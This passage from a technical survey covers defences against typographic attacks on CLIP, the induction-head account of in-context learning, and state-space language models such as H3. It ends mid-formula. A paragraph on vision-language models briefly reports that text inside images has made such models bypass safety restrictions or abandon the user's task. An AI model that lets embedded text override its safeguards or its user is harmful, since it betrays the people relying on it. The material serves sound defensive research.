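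Anyone who found an attention head described by phrases about writing could try removing it as a defence, but none of the teams that compared defences tested this, so there is no figure for accuracy under attack to compare with the others. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, judged that earlier decompositions had shown little beyond the superficial observation that some heads respond to letters. Removing a whole head can also affect more than the model's response to text, because a model has far fewer heads than concepts and one head may handle several.

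### Switching off the parts that read text

Hufe and colleagues did build a defence from the heads. They first trained two linear probes at every layer of five vision transformers, one to identify the object in an attacked picture and one to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose steeply in the second half of the network, until the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time. The attention layers added this information, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

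To find them, the team wrote text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture went to the patches with text. Dyslexify, the resulting defence, works through the heads from the highest share to the lowest:

1. It stops the head from writing to the class token and measures accuracy on attacked and clean pictures.
2. It leaves the head switched off if accuracy on attacked pictures has improved, and otherwise restores it.
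3. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

The procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any of the five. It uses knowledge of the model's internals to choose the order in which it tries the heads, but it keeps a head off only if the model's answers improve. The procedure is therefore partly trial and error, and it needs labelled examples of the attack, much as Defense-Prefix does.

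Hufe and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the vulnerability. Forcing the selected heads to attend more to the class token and less to the picture weakened the attacks, and doing the opposite strengthened them. OpenAI's researchers did not report such a direct test for the finance neuron. However, the test supports a different explanation, which involves attention heads in vision transformers rather than neurons in a convolutional network, so the team had to locate the heads afresh.

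On the second-smallest model, Dyslexify beat Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% to 62.2%) and on the smallest collection (76.4% to 71.8%), but lost on the photographs that Materzyńska and her co-authors gathered (60.6% to 82.8%). General accuracy fell slightly, by 0.2 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and by between 1 and 2 points on pictures of food and aircraft.

The loss in reading ability was much larger. On a test of recognising printed words, accuracy in the smallest model fell from about 55% to 25%, and all five models got substantially worse. Hufe and colleagues regard this as a drawback inherent in the method, and recommend it only where misleading text is a bigger risk than an inability to read. Their example is a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Written labels cut its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify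 raised it back to 81.4%. Defense-Prefix causes no permanent loss of reading ability, because it leaves the image encoder unchanged and a user who wants CLIP to read can omit the prefix.

Hufe and colleagues used a single head's attention to detect added text in pictures. Given one picture with added text and one without, this method identified the one with added text about 89% of the time. A linear probe trained for the task was perfect on the same data, but it seemed to have learned quirks of the synthetic lettering, since it missed many pictures with real text, while the head responded to watermarks and copyright notices already in the pictures. The probe may therefore have been less useful than the head, despite being simpler and scoring higher, though the evidence is only suggestive because the team looked through pictures rather than running a measured test.

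Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, worked with smaller units than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature will mean one thing. Theirs had 49,152 features. They compared each feature's average activation on clean pictures and on copies with wrong labels, selected the features that were clearly more active on the copies, and added others that pointed in similar directions. Setting the resulting 495 features to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

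Their claim of state-of-the-art performance is somewhat overstated. Their method scored 67% on the smallest collection, against 66% for Defense-Prefix, a difference of about one photograph out of 110. Defense-Prefix did better on the other two, by 73% to 72% and by 83% to 79%. Using both defences together raised the score on the last of these collections to 88%. They are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes the category names and the other method changes the image encoder.

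In 2026, Liu and colleagues also targeted attention heads, using a method that finds them without examples of the attack. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar in purpose to an autoencoder, on each head's output. For every feature, they gathered the pictures that activated it most and used CLIP to measure how similar those pictures were. The pictures that activate a mallard feature are very similar, while those that activate a text feature include book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little in common except the writing. Heads whose features are activated by unusually dissimilar pictures are therefore likely to be the ones that process text. An alternative score measures how far each feature's activation depends on patches that contain text. In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues then stopped the class token from attending to any part of the picture.

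They checked the choice of heads more thoroughly than the other teams did. In each of five models, they switched off twenty random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the chosen set. On average, this changed accuracy by −5 to +8 points on attacked pictures and lowered it by 4 to 12 points on clean ones. Switching off the heads chosen by picture similarity raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 13 to 23 points. This beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

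Finding these heads may not require a sparse dictionary. Liu and colleagues also ranked heads directly, using gradients to measure how much of each head's effect came from the text. This ranking agreed with the actual effect of silencing each head slightly better than the dictionary's text score did. On the larger of the two models tested, it was about as good as the picture-similarity score. The dictionary's main advantage is that it can find the heads from ordinary pictures with no text added.

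### How the defences compare

None of these studies tests all three kinds of defence on the same data. Azuma and Matsui compared the two black-box methods with the projection. Hufe, Joseph and Liu each compared their own intervention with Defense-Prefix. Liu also included Dyslexify but left out Joseph's method because its code was not available. These comparisons are hard to combine, as the results on RTA-100 show.

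| Defence | Measured by | CLIP image encoder | Accuracy undefended | Accuracy defended | Change on clean pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | Azuma and Matsui | ViT-B/32 | 47.2% | 53.6% | −1.9 |
| Learned projection | Azuma and Matsui | ViT-B/32 | 47.2% | 57.6% | −12.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | Azuma and Matsui | ViT-B/32 | 47.2% | 58.0% | −0.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 66% | 73% | not given |
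| Sparse autoencoder | Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 66% | 72% | −0.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | Liu and colleagues | Average of five | 55.1% | 63.6% | −0.1 |
| Dyslexify | Liu and colleagues | Average of five | 55.1% | 66.1% | −0.3 |
| Heads chosen by text score | Liu and colleagues | Average of five | 55.1% | 70.8% | −0.4 |

Azuma and Matsui tested an encoder of the same design as Joseph and colleagues did, on the same collection, yet the two undefended models differ by 19 points, more than any defence in the table gained. The clean tests also differ. Azuma and Matsui averaged ten datasets, Joseph and colleagues used ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues used ImageNet-100. Testing on ImageNet-100 favours Defense-Prefix, because the prefix learns from pictures in those 100 categories. The projection's 12-point loss would probably be smaller on ImageNet alone, where Azuma and Matsui measured a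 loss of about 8 points.

In Liu's comparison, methods that locate heads have an advantage, which is greatest in large models. On Materzyńska's photographs, Defense-Prefix and switching off the heads chosen by picture similarity each brought the smallest model to around 85% accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy was 42.5% with no defence, 50.0% with the prefix and 83.1% with the heads switched off. However, switching off these heads lowered the largest model's accuracy on clean pictures by 3.3 points, well above the loss of up to 1% reported in the paper's abstract, which is an average over the five models. A modified version, which switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong for a picture without text, reduced the loss to 0.4 points but weakened the protection somewhat.

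Liu's lead over Dyslexify is less certain. The 66.1% for Dyslexify in the table comes from Liu's own run of the published code. Hufe and colleagues, who used more data to select the heads, had reported results that average 68.5% for the same five models. On the smallest collection, their reported average is slightly better than that of either of Liu's main methods.

Hufe and colleagues added a blurring defence to their study at a reviewer's suggestion. An off-the-shelf text detector finds the writing in each picture, and a standard filter blurs those regions before CLIP receives the image. On ImageNet-100 pictures with words typed over them, blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 points in the smallest and almost 11 in the second largest. Accuracy on pictures without added words stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Using both defences together rarely did better than blurring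 alone.

Hufe and colleagues replied that blurring adds work for every image, whereas Dyslexify modifies the model once, and that blurring reveals nothing about how CLIP works. The extra work matters to engineers, particularly those who process millions of images. The second point is true, but it is a reason to study the heads, not to use them as a defence. A better reason for caution about blurring is that the test used typed words in three common fonts. A text detector may miss handwriting or faint lettering that CLIP can still read, and the team did not report results for blurring on the photographs of real notes.

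Knowledge of CLIP's internals led to a working defence against typographic attacks. It is apparently the best one available to someone who has a large model, cannot retrain it and does not want to preprocess every picture. But several other defences came first, and an engineer in 2021 who had heard about the labelled apple could have set up a text detector and a blur filter without knowing anything about neurons or attention heads.

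### Newer models that read pictures

Many current AI systems attach an image encoder to a large language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. In these systems, misleading text can do more harm than causing a wrong label. Hufe and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which writing inside an image made such a model bypass its safety restrictions or diverted it from the user's task. Simple defences such as blurring all text are also harder to use, because people expect these systems to read menus, forms and road signs.

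Defences built for CLIP do not carry over directly to vision-language models. Dyslexify protects only the class token, but many of these models also pass the tokens for individual image patches to the language model, so misleading text can still reach it. Liu and colleagues therefore silenced the selected heads completely when they tested three families of openly available models from 2025, Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The test used multiple-choice questions about pictures, some of them clean and others containing misleading text at three levels of difficulty, with 3,166 questions at each level.

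Silencing the heads helped Gemma and Qwen a little and made no difference to InternVL, which was already more robust. In the tests where Liu and colleagues also tried a random set of heads, the improvement was about one percentage point. Silencing the random heads worked just as well on the easy and medium questions, to within five answers. Silencing the chosen heads did better only on the hardest questions, by 28 answers out of 3,166. Because there was only one random set for comparison, this is weak evidence that the defence works by stopping the model from reading. Liu and colleagues did not claim that their way of choosing heads is superior in these models.

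The attacks still succeeded on some questions, so the weakness found in CLIP remained four years later. Most of the harm may persist when the heads are switched off, so the small gain from the defence does not measure how serious the weakness is. The tests used mid-sized open models from 2025, and the largest commercial systems of 2026 may be more or less easily misled.

The researchers who built the defences generally credit the 2021 neuron study with exposing the attack. Materzyńska and her co-authors also took their research question from it, but none of these researchers used the neurons it identified to choose which parts of a model to repair. None of these studies is a developer's account of protecting its own product, so they don't show whether any company has based a safeguard on a neuron-level finding.

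## Induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning

Researchers at Anthropic first found induction heads in 2021 while analyzing transformers with only one or two layers, far too small for practical use. A year later the group suggested that these heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a language model gets better at a task by using information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can paste three examples of a format into a chatbot and get a fourth in the same style, though nobody programmed this ability. The evidence for the explanation is strong in small models and for literal repetition, but weaker in large models, and there is little sign that anyone has used it to build or repair a large model.

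### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs Durs". A typical small model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the right next token is "ley". The sequence has the form A B … A, with "urs" as A and "ley" as B. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. At the first "ley", a head in the first layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it. The activations at this position now represent "ley" and also record that "urs" came before it.
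2. When the text reaches "urs" again, the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from "urs". It compares this with the keys at earlier positions, which encode the token that came before each of them. The best match is at "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position and raises its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

The algebra is short, and Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, give the general form. Let x_j be the activation vector at position j, written as a row. An attention head at position i computes

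a_ij = softmax_j (x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

where j runs over the positions up to i and d is the length of the head's query and key vectors. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices and determines where it attends. W_OV combines its value and output matrices and determines what it writes.

Now let e(t) be the vector for token t. If the first-layer head attends only to the preceding token and its own W_OV matrix is P, then x_j contains e(t_j) + e(t_{j−1}) · P. The induction head's matching score therefore includes the term

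e(t_i) · W_QK · Pᵀ · e(t_{j−1})ᵀ

which compares the current token with the one before position j. In an induction head, this term is large when the two tokens are the same. For the copying part, the head adds e(t_j) · W_OV · U to the logits, where U converts activations into logits, and the result favours t_j itself. In small models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, could detect both parts from the weights alone. The relevant matrices have positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that they tend to map a token to itself rather than to something else.

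The head applies the same rule whatever A and B are, rather than using a memorised table of word pairs, so it also works on sequences that never appeared in training. The mechanism needs two layers because an earlier layer must record the preceding token before the induction head can use that information.

Different weights can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends one place further along. Weights are also much harder to read in models with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the layers between attention layers that process each position separately. The team therefore defined induction heads by what they do. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of English would not help, and then repeated the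 sequence. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Some were small models with up to six layers, with and without MLPs. Others came from a series that Anthropic already used for research, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the team used a simple score:

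in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A model that benefits from context has a lower loss at token 500, so its score is negative, and the size of the gap shows how much it benefits.

In every model with at least two layers, most of the gap in loss between token 50 and token 500 opened abruptly. It was under 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) before the change and about 0.4 afterwards, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. The change came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the team's main comparison, and slightly earlier in the small models. Induction heads appeared in the same period, as did the bump in the training curve that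 Olah pointed out. Such a bump is unusual because the curve averages over so many predictions that most new abilities leave no trace in it.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" where the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

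After the change, the score was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, which should have made readers more cautious about it. Large models are better at predicting every token, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten, so subtracting the loss at token 50 removes most of it. Olsson and colleagues called the constant score strange and found similar results with other choices of token. They also acknowledged that many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is learning a specific task from a few examples in the prompt. Large models are far better at that than a two-layer model, so a score that is nearly the same for both misses much of what makes in-context learning useful.

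### Causes in small models, correlations in large ones

Induction heads and in-context learning may have appeared at the same time because they had a common cause. The models may have been learning to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads only one of several results. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility and ran two kinds of experiment to test their explanation.

In one, they changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough for an induction head. Each head could blend the key at every position with the key at the position before:

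new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

The function σ turns the learned number α into a proportion between 0 and 1. Blending the keys does the job of the first-layer head, because the key at "ley" can now carry information about "urs". If induction heads drive the improvement, a one-layer model with blended keys should undergo an abrupt change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. It did, and two-layer models with blended keys changed earlier than usual. This result is impressive evidence because the team derived the prediction from the mechanism. It shows that the ability to form induction heads is enough to produce the abrupt gain, though a large model may also have other ways to use context.

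In the other experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained models one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. The results in small models with MLPs suggested the same but were harder to interpret, because removing a head also affects the MLPs that use its output. In one six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads changed the score in the opposite direction, and the researchers could not explain why.

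The team had no such ablations for the full-scale models. Its case for those models rested on timing, which it could measure only coarsely because it had saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the matching words in a sentence's English, French and German versions. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both also passed the test on random tokens. These examples make it plausible that induction heads could support more abstract learning, with A and B standing for similar things rather than identical tokens. But they are a few hand-picked heads, and the team called its evidence for large models correlational.

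### How much of an induction head is induction

By December 2023, the argument had turned to whether the name "induction heads" describes the heads accurately. In the debate by Greenblatt and colleagues, Shlegeris disputed that induction heads exist, meaning that no heads are well explained by the hypothesis that "they do induction". He thought the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation by his preferred measure. Nanda found that figure absurdly low and asked how the hypothesis would score on the usual measure of completeness if a short program for strict induction replaced the head. On that measure, 0% means the program does no better than the head's average output, and 100% means it matches the real head. Shlegeris agreed that the program would score much higher than 1% and guessed 10 to 20%. Greenblatt thought that sounded right, given their experiments at Redwood Research.

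Nanda's reply was narrower than the popular account of induction heads. He said that the 2021 work had found an induction term in the weights of certain heads but hadn't shown that those heads did nothing else. The 2022 work had found heads that behave inductively on repeated random tokens. He didn't claim that large models contain heads devoted purely to induction, or that anyone understood the mechanism in those models. He expected many variants, such as heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one, or that choose between two continuations when token A has been followed by both B and C. He did think that a few heads in each model are clearly inductive, that most have nothing to do with induction, and that this pattern recurs across models. He also described the heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters as causally linked to in-context learning, which goes beyond the published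 ablations.

The experiments Greenblatt had in mind used a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. If a hypothesis about a circuit implies that some activations don't matter for a behaviour, the researcher replaces them with activations from an unrelated text and checks whether the behaviour persists. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with two apparent induction heads, testing only at tokens where induction tends to be useful. Giving the two heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

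In the standard account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its keys depend only on the preceding tokens as recorded by the first-layer head, and its values depend only on the token it copies. The team tested these three claims separately and together, then relaxed them in stages.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
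| Also includes the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also lets four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The copying part of the standard account holds up well. The matching part is too simple, because the heads also use tokens further back and information from several other first-layer heads. Someone who expects an induction head's attention to depend only on one earlier copy of one token will therefore often misjudge where it attends. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, since the team reached it by leaving the normal behavior of four heads intact. The team considered the 86% hypothesis a better compromise because it makes more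 specific claims.

The published 35% and Shlegeris's 10 to 20% measure different things. Causal scrubbing restricts what information reaches the head, but not how the head uses it. A program that does strict induction would be more restrictive and would probably recover less. The choice of tokens also favoured induction. So the experiment is compatible with his guess but doesn't confirm it, and it covers only one tiny model. When the team asked some of Olsson's co-authors to predict the result from a description of the test, their guesses were roughly right, which suggests that the people who promoted the explanation already knew it was incomplete.

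Shlegeris is right that strict induction is a poor substitute for the heads. This only slightly weakens Nanda's claim that a small set of heads does something like induction in many models, but such a loose description is much less useful to an engineer than a strict one would be.

### Tests in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested how removing induction heads affects large models' ability to learn tasks from examples, which Olsson's team could not do. They used two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average over unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

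Several of the tasks used patterns the models could not have memorised. In one, the model had to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to distinguish pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). When the prompt contained ten examples, removing 3% of Llama's heads (about 30 of 1,024) sharply reduced its accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%.

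| Task, with ten examples | Full model | Top induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| One letter, then another three times | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Letters mirrored around the centre | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Fruit and animal, or furniture and profession | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

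The results for InternLM2 were similar but less dramatic. On ordinary language tasks, the researchers measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads eliminated 64% of this benefit, while removing random heads eliminated 12%. With the induction heads removed, the model did worse on a sentiment task with examples than without. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

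The table's column on blocking shows the results of a more specific experiment. Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier ones of its kind, so a fruit could not attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. On most tasks, Llama lost nearly as much accuracy as when the heads were removed, and InternLM2 usually lost more. They concluded that the heads work mainly through this attention pattern. However, the block also stops the final colon from attending to the labels, which follow the earlier colons in these prompts. This would impair a head just as much if it found the labels in some other way, so the experiment is weaker evidence for induction than it first appears.

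The most serious challenge to the explanation came a year later, when Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with another kind of head in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Other researchers had found that the average output of these other heads over examples of a task, such as translating words, can make a model do the task even without useful examples. They called this output a function vector.

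To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average ā from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer y rose:

score = p(y | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

The 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores were mostly different from the 2% with the highest induction scores. The two groups had no overlap in seven of the twelve models and 5 to 15% overlap in the other five. But function-vector heads tended to have higher induction scores than about 90% of a model's heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Researchers who remove a model's top induction heads are therefore likely to remove some heads that perform both functions.

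Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without correcting for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. They then repeated the test, leaving in place any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now made about as little difference as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

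They also tried Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The choice of measure accounts for much of the conflict with the 2022 findings. Olsson's team had explained how models get better at predicting text as they read more of it, and many readers took this as an explanation of how models learn tasks from examples.

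It is less clear that Yin and Steinhardt have overturned Crosbie and Shutova's results. Their explanation, that Crosbie and Shutova unknowingly removed heads with both functions, is plausible, but their 19 test tasks did not include the letter patterns or the "Foo" and "Bar" labels. Many of their tasks are ones the model can probably already do, so the examples mainly have to indicate which task to perform. A function vector seems well suited to that. When the labels are meaningless, the model has to look up which label went with which pattern, and induction may matter more.

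Ablation can also understate how much a component matters. According to *The Hydra Effect*, when researchers remove an attention layer from a large language model, a later layer often appears to take over its function. Induction heads could therefore matter in the intact model even if removing them does little harm. But removing function-vector heads did serious harm, and they presumably have backups too, so backups would explain the difference only if induction heads have much better ones.

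Induction heads may still be important during training. In the Pythia models, whose intermediate versions are public, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads emerged around step 16,000. Many of them started with high induction scores that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, they say, these heads may perform both functions throughout and only appear to stop performing induction as their attention spreads. An experiment that prevents induction heads from forming and checks whether function vectors still develop would help settle this, but they left it to others.

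### What an engineer could do with the explanation

The strongest practical result is the one-layer model with blended keys. Olsson and colleagues used the mechanism to correctly predict that a small design change, which adds only one number per head, would give a model an ability it otherwise lacked. They made the change to test their theory and did not offer it as an improvement to models in use, which have enough layers to form induction heads without it.

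The explanation might also help with diagnosis, since it accounts for mistakes in which a model relies too heavily on what followed a word earlier in the text, as with "Mrs Potter". Someone who saw such a mistake could check whether the model's induction heads were attending to the earlier passage and, if so, try weakening them. Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest that this would do serious harm, since removing even 1% of heads can badly damage a model's ability to learn from examples. Neither they nor Olsson's team tried to fix a fault this way.

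Induction heads could also be used to monitor a training run. They normally appear within the first few billion tokens, so a developer could treat their absence as a sign that something has gone wrong. But their formation also shows up as a bump in the loss curve, which developers already watch, and in the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. Induction heads are also a poor guide to later progress, because Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy kept improving long after the heads had formed. A developer who cares about few-shot learning can measure it directly by giving the model few-shot tasks at each checkpoint.

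The simplest alternative is to run the test that Olsson's team used to identify the heads, but without examining the model's internals. A developer gives the model a random sequence twice and compares its predictions on the two copies. If they are much better on the second copy, the model can do induction. This requires only the output probabilities and takes seconds. Anyone who wants to edit or remove the heads responsible would still need to look inside the model to locate them, but the test shows whether the model has the ability, which is what most developers would want to know.

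Researchers have even removed attention heads, which could make a model cheaper to run, without relying on the induction-head explanation. Crosbie and Shutova describe a 2023 study in which researchers cut up to 70% of the attention heads from a 66-billion-parameter model with little loss of performance on a range of tasks. They chose the heads by how much each contributed to performance, and only afterwards checked whether the important ones were induction heads. They found some overlap, so knowing about induction helped them describe the heads they had kept.

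Olsson and colleagues hoped for a different benefit. They were concerned that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly during training, and thought that a sudden change they could trace to particular components would be a good place to study the problem. They had also wondered whether in-context learning might involve a model running its own internal optimisation process, with goals its developers had not chosen. They saw no sign of this, and in their small models a simple matching rule accounted for most of the in-context learning score. This is mildly reassuring about those models but offers little reassurance about large ones, where Yin and Steinhardt attribute few-shot learning mainly to a mechanism that researchers understand less well.

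## Induction tasks in the design of sequence models

Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state-space models, which handle long texts with less computation than transformers. Both of his examples, H3 and BASED, came mainly from Stanford, where he works. The papers on these models partly support his claim. H3's designers drew on research into induction heads for their tests and built a layer that could pass them. But one of the two tests was older than the transformer, and researchers later categorized the models' mistakes to find what H3 still lacked, without examining the models' internals.

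### What a fixed-size memory loses

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all the tokens it has read, so its memory grows with the text, and the work of processing a whole text grows with the square of the length. A state-space model instead keeps a state, a list of numbers that always has the same size. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, write the update at position i as

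x_i = A · x_{i−1} + B · u_i

y_i = C · x_i + D · u_i

where u_i is the layer's input, x_i is the state and y_i is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same for every token. Generating the ten-thousandth token therefore takes no more work than generating the tenth. Training is efficient too, because with fixed matrices the output is a convolution, a weighted sum of earlier inputs in which each weight depends only on how far back the input lies. The fast Fourier transform computes this in time proportional to N log N for N tokens.

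State-space models are worse than transformers at exact recall. If a contract names the tenant on page 1 and the model needs the name on page 40, a transformer can retrieve it directly, but a state-space model can use it only if the name is still in its state. A state-space model with fixed weights can pick out the token five places back, but not the token that followed the last appearance of the current word, which is what an induction head retrieves.

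By 2022 state-space models were among the best for audio and time series but did worse than transformers on text. Researchers usually measure performance on text by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Two small tests and a new layer

Fu and colleagues suspected that state-space models lacked particular abilities that attention has. To find out which, they used two artificial tasks that Olsson's team had linked to in-context learning:

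- In the induction-head test, the model reads 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears once in the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time.
- In associative recall, the model reads pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and has to produce the matching value, in this case 2.

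Small two-layer models were trained on 5,000 examples of each task. The table also gives perplexities for much larger models, with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text. S4D is a simplified version of S4, an influential state-space model from 2021. Gated State Spaces (GSS) was designed specifically for language.

| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
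|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models lacked two abilities: storing a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. They designed H3 to provide both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes queries Q, keys K and values V from its input, but it combines them as

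output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and each SSM is a small state-space model. In the shift model, the matrix A moves every entry of the state along by one place, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], so the state holds the most recent inputs in order. The diagonal model can hold a value for the rest of the sequence. Fu and colleagues show how one layer could solve the example above for the key "a":

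1. The shift model delays the key by one token. When the layer reaches "2", it therefore has a signal that the preceding token was "a".
2. Multiplying this signal by V lets "2" through. Values that follow other keys are multiplied by zero.
3. The diagonal model stores "2".
4. At the final "a", multiplying by Q releases the stored value.

An induction head works in much the same way. H3's shift corresponds to the first-layer head that records the preceding token, and its last multiplication does the matching. The shift also resembles the blended keys in the one-layer models that Olsson's team built. But Fu and colleagues explain the shift as a response to what the tests required, so the resemblance does not establish that they copied the idea.

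Nanda said on AXRP that induction heads might have inspired S4, but he probably meant H3. S4 came out in 2021, before the main study of induction heads, and its simplified version did badly on the induction-head test.

### What the new layer was worth

H3, a layer built to pass two tests that use no real language, reduced the perplexity gap between state-space models and transformers on web text from 3.4 points to 0.4. On this evidence, Potts has a reasonable case.

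The table's last column weakens the case for designing a layer around induction. Fu and colleagues also tested hybrids that kept ordinary attention in two of the 12 layers. This improved H3 by 1.4 points and GSS by 4.2, so both hybrids beat the full transformer, and H3's lead over GSS shrank from 3 points to 0.2. GSS had scored barely above chance on the induction-head test, so an engineer could have had nearly all of the benefit by keeping two attention layers, without a layer designed for induction. The designers of GSS had already found that adding attention helped. However, the two attention layers need a memory that grows with the text, so H3 without attention is still the better choice for someone who needs a memory of fixed size.

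The results that made H3 look competitive with published language models also came from hybrids. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

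H3 without attention did much worse on language tasks than its perplexity suggests. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, a version with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4% without examples in the prompt. Two transformers of the same size averaged 50.1% and 50.8%, and the hybrid averaged 53.9%. The gap was especially large on a test that needs recall, the ability H3 was supposed to have gained. In this test, the model fills a blank with a name from a news passage. H3 scored 15.8%, while the transformers scored 44.9% and 39.6%.

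### Passing the tests and failing on text

Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy* by adding harder versions of the tests, for example with larger vocabularies. They described their tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and used them to identify three properties of attention that an alternative should have: its effect on a sequence depends on the content, it can connect tokens at any distance, and it needs no extra parameters for longer texts.

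Their model, Hyena, alternates long convolutions with multiplications:

z¹_t = v_t

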